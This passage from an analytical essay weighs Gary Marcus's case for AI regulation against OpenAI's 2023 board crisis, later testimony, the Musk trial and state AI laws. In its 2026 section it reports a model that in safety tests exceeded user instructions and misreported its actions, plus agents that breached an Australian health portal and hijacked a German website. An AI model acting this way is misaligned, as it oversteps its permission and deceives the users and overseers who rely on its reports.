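2. Those checks failed. Employees and investors reversed the board's biggest decision, and OpenAI let safety commitments lapse.
3. They failed because of money and competition, which press on every leading AI company.
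4. So the public cannot rely on a leading AI company to restrain itself.
5. When restraint fails, people outside the company bear much of the harm.
6. So public bodies should set binding rules and enforce them.

OpenAI was a good case to learn from because few companies had given a board so much formal power over investors. Its failure can show that a promising structure does not always work, but not that every structure will fail. The old board may have lost because it refused to explain itself, rather than because of the structure. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its third step.

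Marcus's best evidence comes from another company, Microsoft. In 2016 it released a chatbot called Tay and withdrew it within a day when it started repeating Nazi slogans. In 2023 its new chatbot, known as Sydney, told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft patched the product and kept it available. Marcus told Hendrix that the success of ChatGPT had made the difference, because executives could now see how much money was at stake. The comparison is useful because it covers one company before and after the incentives changed. But it rests on only two incidents, and an embarrassing conversation with a reporter is arguably less serious than Nazi slogans.

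He also pointed to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. Marcus accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of warning that AI might kill everyone while doing nothing to slow the race. Anthropic usually answers that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-minded companies at the front. That may be a good reason to stay in the race, but by giving it Anthropic also concedes that a company acting alone cannot do much to slow the race.

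The argument is much weaker if it rests on Altman's character, because OpenAI could then have solved the problem by replacing him, without a federal agency. Much of the May 2024 list concerns Altman personally, which makes the argument less clear. By the time of the book, Marcus had moved toward incentives. In the excerpt *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public* (2024), he inferred that the employees had rallied behind Altman mainly to save their planned share sale, citing a Business Insider report that nobody really wanted to follow him to Microsoft. If Marcus was right, they would have fought for any chief executive who would preserve the sale.

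Within a week of Altman's return, the legal scholars and policy writers Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had made the structural argument, which did not depend on whether he was honest. In *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, they argued that a company that values both safety and sales will keep having to choose between them, and that sales tend to win in the long run. They noted reports that OpenAI had rushed out ChatGPT partly because it feared Anthropic would release a chatbot first. They also compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government spent decades encouraging voluntary standards while companies kept shipping insecure software because slowing down for security was not profitable.

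Lostri and colleagues wrongly assumed that the board had fired Altman for moving too fast. WilmerHale later ruled out the pace of development as a cause, so their account of commerce defeating caution is too simple. But the directors lost control regardless of what caused the dispute, so most of the structural argument still holds. Lostri and colleagues also stopped at the fourth step. They wrote that society cannot leave the decision to the industry, but took no position on whether regulation was the right strategy overall. Marcus went further, and his critics have most to say about that part of his argument.

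### Better boards or lighter rules

One alternative to outside regulation is to fix the company's own governance. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* presents the failure at OpenAI as one of accountability, in which everyone was at the mercy of four directors who barely explained themselves. It proposes more democratic corporate governance, which it says would have a better claim to represent humanity than appointed directors do and would be quicker than the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". Marcus cannot use the OpenAI case to refute this proposal, because nobody had tried it there. But a company that adopts good governance voluntarily can later change it, as OpenAI did when it removed its caps on investors' returns in 2025, and a law to prevent that would itself be external regulation.

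Michael Rosen, reviewing the book in the Washington Free Beacon's *AI in the Crosshairs*, preferred standards written by industry associations with members of many sizes. He argued that the AI giants largely want government regulation because it would lock out smaller competitors. Marcus had already objected that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Rosen insisted that an association's rules could be both independent and enforceable. FINRA, a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers, offers some precedent, but a federal agency supervises it, so it is a better model for combining the two approaches than for doing without government.

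Rosen's point about the giants is harder for Marcus to dismiss, because it is close to his own warning about capture. If lobbying usually wins, companies have a strong reason to try to capture a powerful new agency. Independent scientists might help, but companies could try to influence who appoints them. Rules that force companies to publish information are less vulnerable to capture than a licensing system, since journalists, researchers and rival firms can use the information even when the regulator is weak.

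### Two tests from 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In those tests, the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision in the words quoted in the title of Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

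This is real evidence against Marcus, because a company under intense commercial pressure ran its own tests, disliked the results and gave up a launch. Anyone who says that AI companies never restrain themselves has to explain that decision. The more careful claim, that the public cannot rely on them to do so, still holds, because OpenAI wrote the standard, judged the model against it and could lower it next time. OpenAI also had business reasons for caution, since customers do not want an agent that disobeys them and then misreports what it did.

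The other event was worse for self-regulation. In November 2026, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, had breached a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

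The delay does not by itself prove concealment, because a company can report only what it has noticed. But OpenAI had much less to gain from acting well here, since telling a foreign government about a breach brings embarrassment and perhaps new laws, whereas holding back a faulty product protects a company's customers and reputation. The two cases suggest that self-regulation is most dependable when safety also serves the business. This supports a legal duty to report incidents by a deadline more clearly than it supports Marcus's whole program.

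### What became law

The first big fight was over California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill about catastrophic harm from AI. Late negotiations had removed a new state agency and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the changes "broke my heart", but he still supported the bill because he thought the threat of liability might make companies more careful and because it protected whistleblowers. He also complained that Altman had told the Senate he favored regulation while his team worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

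Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. According to *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give people a "false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* defended the veto, arguing that the bill tried to do too much at once, and noted that Newsom had by his own count signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. That is a fair argument for several narrow laws, which Marcus also wanted, but it does little to justify leaving catastrophic risk out of them.

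In 2025 Marcus opposed a provision in a federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Hester and Marcus (2025), in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees*, objected that it would block state laws on deepfakes and on AI used in important decisions without putting any federal rules in their place. "Self-regulation has repeatedly failed the public," they wrote. Supporters of the ban, such as the Consumer Choice Center in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, warned of 50 different sets of rules. Marcus had expressed a similar worry a year earlier, writing that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" could stifle AI development. His positions are consistent if he would accept one national standard but refuses to give up state laws without federal rules to replace them.

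The House of Representatives passed an early version of the ban in May, but Congress removed it from the final bill. Bullock (2025) reported that Republicans tried again in November through the annual defense bill. Marcus (2025) attacked a parallel White House effort in *Mayday the White House is attempting to circumvent Congress*. In December President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), there was still no federal statute overriding state laws at the end of November 2026. Colorado had nevertheless replaced its law, one that Hester and Marcus had wanted to protect, with a weaker one based on giving people notice.

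By then two states had enacted parts of what Marcus asked for. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and allows civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It does not require safety tests, as Edwards (2025) stressed in *California’s newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, then amended it to match California's law closely, though with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, *The new frontier*). Both laws set up state reporting systems, and neither was designed to make a company notify a foreign government like Australia's.

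The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which Marcus supported. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks and publish a summary of their training data. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, was still pending in late November 2026. Its sponsors had not settled how far it should override stronger state laws. Congress has not created the AI agency that Marcus wanted or required companies to test their models before release.

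## What books, sworn testimony and a trial added in 2025 and 2026

Marcus's case for regulation could hold even if Altman had been honest with his directors, but Marcus kept citing the firing as proof that Altman had not been. When Marcus first defended the old board, in December 2023, his evidence was little more than a magazine article and the terms of a settlement. Since then, two reporters have published books about OpenAI, several of the people involved have testified under oath, and OpenAI has rebuilt the structure that let its board fire a chief executive.

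### Two books, an archive and a blog post

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, published *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, in May 2025. In March, her newspaper had run an extract about the firing. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the extract, the directors came to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go. Hagey supplied details the directors had held back. In her account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

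Toner had said on the 2024 podcast that Altman misinformed directors about safety processes, but she gave no specific example. Hagey's account describes a specific occasion and includes a number. Because approvals leave records, anyone with access to OpenAI's files could confirm or refute it.

Hagey also reported how the directors learned that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. One of them overheard talk about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the board started asking questions.

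Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from May 2025, draws on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees. These figures come from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志, which also points out that Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding Altman's return, even though she had complained to the board about his management. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, signed it too.

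Interviews on that scale are good evidence of what people at OpenAI believed in 2023. They are weaker evidence of whether Altman lied, because many of the people describing the decisive conversations had taken sides.

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, launched a website called The OpenAI Files in June 2025. It added less, because it mostly gathers earlier reporting and public documents about OpenAI's leadership and governance. It is a handy index, but being included in it doesn't make a story more reliable.

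Altman had given his own account of the firing that January in a blog post, *Reflections*. He called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and wrote that he wished he had done things differently. He admitted some fault in how he had dealt with the board but did not say he had been dishonest.

### Where Sutskever's memo came from

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and the transcript became public about a month later. Sutskever said he had been discussing Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at OpenAI, and that D'Angelo or all three then asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo, and on the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo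 only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions he would "just find a way to make them disappear".

This is the best evidence so far that the candor statement was sincere. Sutskever made the accusation privately to fellow directors before they fired Altman, so nobody could have invented it afterward as an excuse.

It is much weaker evidence that the accusation was true. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with him, asking what he had checked.

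| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | What he checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run | Partly his own dealings with Altman | The lawyer did not ask |
| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati | He did not speak to Kwon |
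| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati criticized him | Screenshots from Murati | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to talk to these people, because he "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors interview several colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. When the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now saw second-hand reports as "an invitation for further investigation".

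He wasn't neutral either, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In one case he faulted Altman for what may be poor management but isn't lying. Altman had neither accepted nor rejected conditions set by Amodei, including that Brockman be fired.

### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, using Sutskever's memos and private notes by Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* reproduces a passage in which Farrow and Marantz write that neither collection "contains a smoking gun". Many of the incidents are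 small, such as Altman allegedly offering two people the same job and telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream.

According to the article, McCauley was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. The article also reported that Altman had once promised Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both thought it necessary, and that the board was alarmed when it later learned of this. All three men confirmed the promise, but Altman disputed the article's description of it as a secret deal to make him chief executive, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic".

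Amodei made a more direct accusation in his notes. He recorded that Altman denied that the Microsoft agreement had a clause letting Microsoft block mergers, even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine that he didn't remember this. Notes from the time are better evidence than memories, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival, and the notes give his side of a quarrel.

According to people on a call soon after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman did not recall saying this. If he did say it, he could have been confessing or expressing exasperation at having just lost his job.

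OpenAI usually responds to these claims by saying they have already been investigated. When Sutskever's deposition came out, a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told The Verge that the board's independent review, conducted by WilmerHale, had "fully examined" the claims and unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, according to Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*. Sutskever confirmed that the investigators had interviewed him, but the public still cannot see how they judged any particular claim. Farrow and Marantz found that some directors had doubts about the review, and one told them there might be "a need for another investigation".

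### The trial

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. He asked that OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to the nonprofit and that both men be removed. Whether the old board had been right was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers spent a good deal of time on it because it bore on Altman's honesty.

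Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing. The directors had seen a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Sutskever stood by his memo. He said he had spent about a year gathering evidence and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His change of sides was therefore not a retraction, though it suggests that by the Monday he thought the firing was doing more harm than Altman had.

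Murati's testimony mattered most for the memo because she had supplied so much of its content. She said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg reported. She also testified that he had told her GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Her testimony put one of the memo's central claims under oath, but it does not independently confirm the memo because she was the original source.

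Altman rejected this portrayal. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, the Daily Journal reported. Few people could honestly say more, and the answer does not help decide whether he lied to the board. According to The Ringer (2026), he described the days after his firing as a "fog of war". Within two days, Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, was texting him from a meeting about his future that he was not allowed to attend. She told him it was going "directionally very bad".

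Nearly everyone who testified had something at stake. Musk owned a competing AI business. Altman was defending his job and his company's structure. Toner and McCauley had their own decision to justify. Sutskever and Murati had founded AI startups since leaving OpenAI, but Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had reasons to avoid criticizing Altman, which makes his refusal to withdraw the accusation more credible.

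On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The jury did not rule on the merits, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Its role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman won the case, but the court made no finding about his firing or whether he had been candid, so Marcus can cite the testimony but not the verdict.

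### What Marcus made of it

Marcus treated each disclosure as confirmation. In *Sam Altman’s pants are totally on fire* (November 2025), he wrote that the Hagey and Hao books "pretty much confirm" that the board had fired Altman for the reason it gave, and that Sutskever's deposition "ought to seal the deal". He did not mention how much of the memo was second-hand.

Most of that post was about government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers. Altman had just written that the company did not have or want them. Marcus accused him of lying because OpenAI had asked the White House a week earlier to consider federal loan guarantees, and concluded, "Nobody should ever trust this man. Ever." Altman's statement had made an exception for American chip factories, for which he said OpenAI had discussed guarantees. Whether he lied therefore depends on what the requested guarantees were for, and Marcus's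 post does not distinguish between data centers and chip factories.

By March 2026 Marcus was applying the same verdict to military contracts. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of its models, including a limit on mass surveillance, and OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. In *Sam Altman’s greed and dishonesty are finally catching up to him*, Marcus accused Altman of publicly supporting Amodei while "negotiating behind his back" and of being open to surveillance. Altman said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance. Marcus wrote that the world was now seeing "what the board saw", reported that "a major boycott is afoot", and joined the call to delete ChatGPT.

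That goes too far. The directors objected to alleged falsehoods about safety reviews and about one another, while the public was angry about a contract it disliked and a chief executive who seemed to be playing both sides. Altman may deserve criticism for both, but a boycott doesn't show whether he misled his board three years earlier.

The New Yorker article brought Marcus back to regulation. In April he asked whether anyone would want Altman "deciding, unilaterally" to release a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or a biological weapon. By September, in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026), his criticism had widened to the whole company. He objected that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder for people to monitor, and he cited a report that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that hijacked a German website. He wanted Congress to investigate and suggested something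 like receivership, in which an outsider runs a troubled company until it has fixed its problems. He wrote that he would not trust OpenAI until it had replaced Altman and Brockman.

Marcus had a better case for outside investigation than for replacing OpenAI's executives. An investigator with legal powers can find out whether OpenAI conceals incidents. New executives would face the same commercial pressures, and Marcus himself wrote in the post that the problem was "systemic".

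### Four claims about the firing

Marcus was right that the old board meant what it said. The memo, Toner's testimony and the WilmerHale findings all support this, and no known document suggests a secret motive.

It is harder to say whether the firing was justified. Hagey's story about the three enhancements, if accurate, shows Altman telling directors something false about safety, and the India episode shows him leaving out something they plainly needed to know. A part-time board depends on its chief executive for most of its information, so it does not need to prove a crime before deciding that it can no longer do its job. But Altman says the problem was miscommunication, and no published document shows that he meant to deceive. The directors had good reason to stop trusting him, but much less reason to skip the interviews that might have shown whether they were right.

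The evidence least supports his original guess about an undisclosed outside business. Toner said there was no single cause, and the known parts of Sutskever's memo are mainly about how Altman treated colleagues. The Startup Fund is the closest match to Marcus's guess, but the directors learned of it months before the firing, and it carried OpenAI's name. Marcus had reasoned that such a sudden firing must have had an immediate trigger, but the directors' fear that Altman would outmaneuver them explains the suddenness just as well. Marcus has quietly stopped pressing the point, and his March 2026 account of the firing mentions only candor.

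Some new facts did not favor the old board, contrary to Marcus's claim in December 2023 that every new fact did. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He also said that Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. This complicates her complaint that Altman tried to push her out, but it does not address her charge that Altman lied to do it.

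Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that the others were "a lot more supportive" than he was. Toner publicly disputed this, saying she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Even so, talks with a competitor while the staff were in revolt were unlikely to reassure anyone. Toner also reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of a charter that put humanity before the company, but a disastrous way to win over people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI.

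The directors' worst mistake was their silence after the firing. Hagey reported that they felt unable to explain themselves without exposing Murati as a source, and had counted on her to calm the staff. They had relied on a witness they could not name, then made her interim chief executive without securing her support. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* asks whether it would have mattered if everyone had known the reasons at the time. It might well have, since even Shear was asking for evidence, and a few documented examples would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty and their shares.

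### Who could fire Altman now

The October 2025 reorganization turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders' returns. Its directors can dismiss the chief executive, as corporate boards normally can. If they refused, the OpenAI Foundation could replace them with directors who would.

In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. Farrow and Marantz counted only one foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation is therefore unlikely to overrule the company's directors. Altman sits on both boards, but he is only one vote among several, and a majority that lost confidence in him would still have the legal power to remove him.

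The old board had that power too, and nothing in the new structure would stop the staff from threatening to walk out again.
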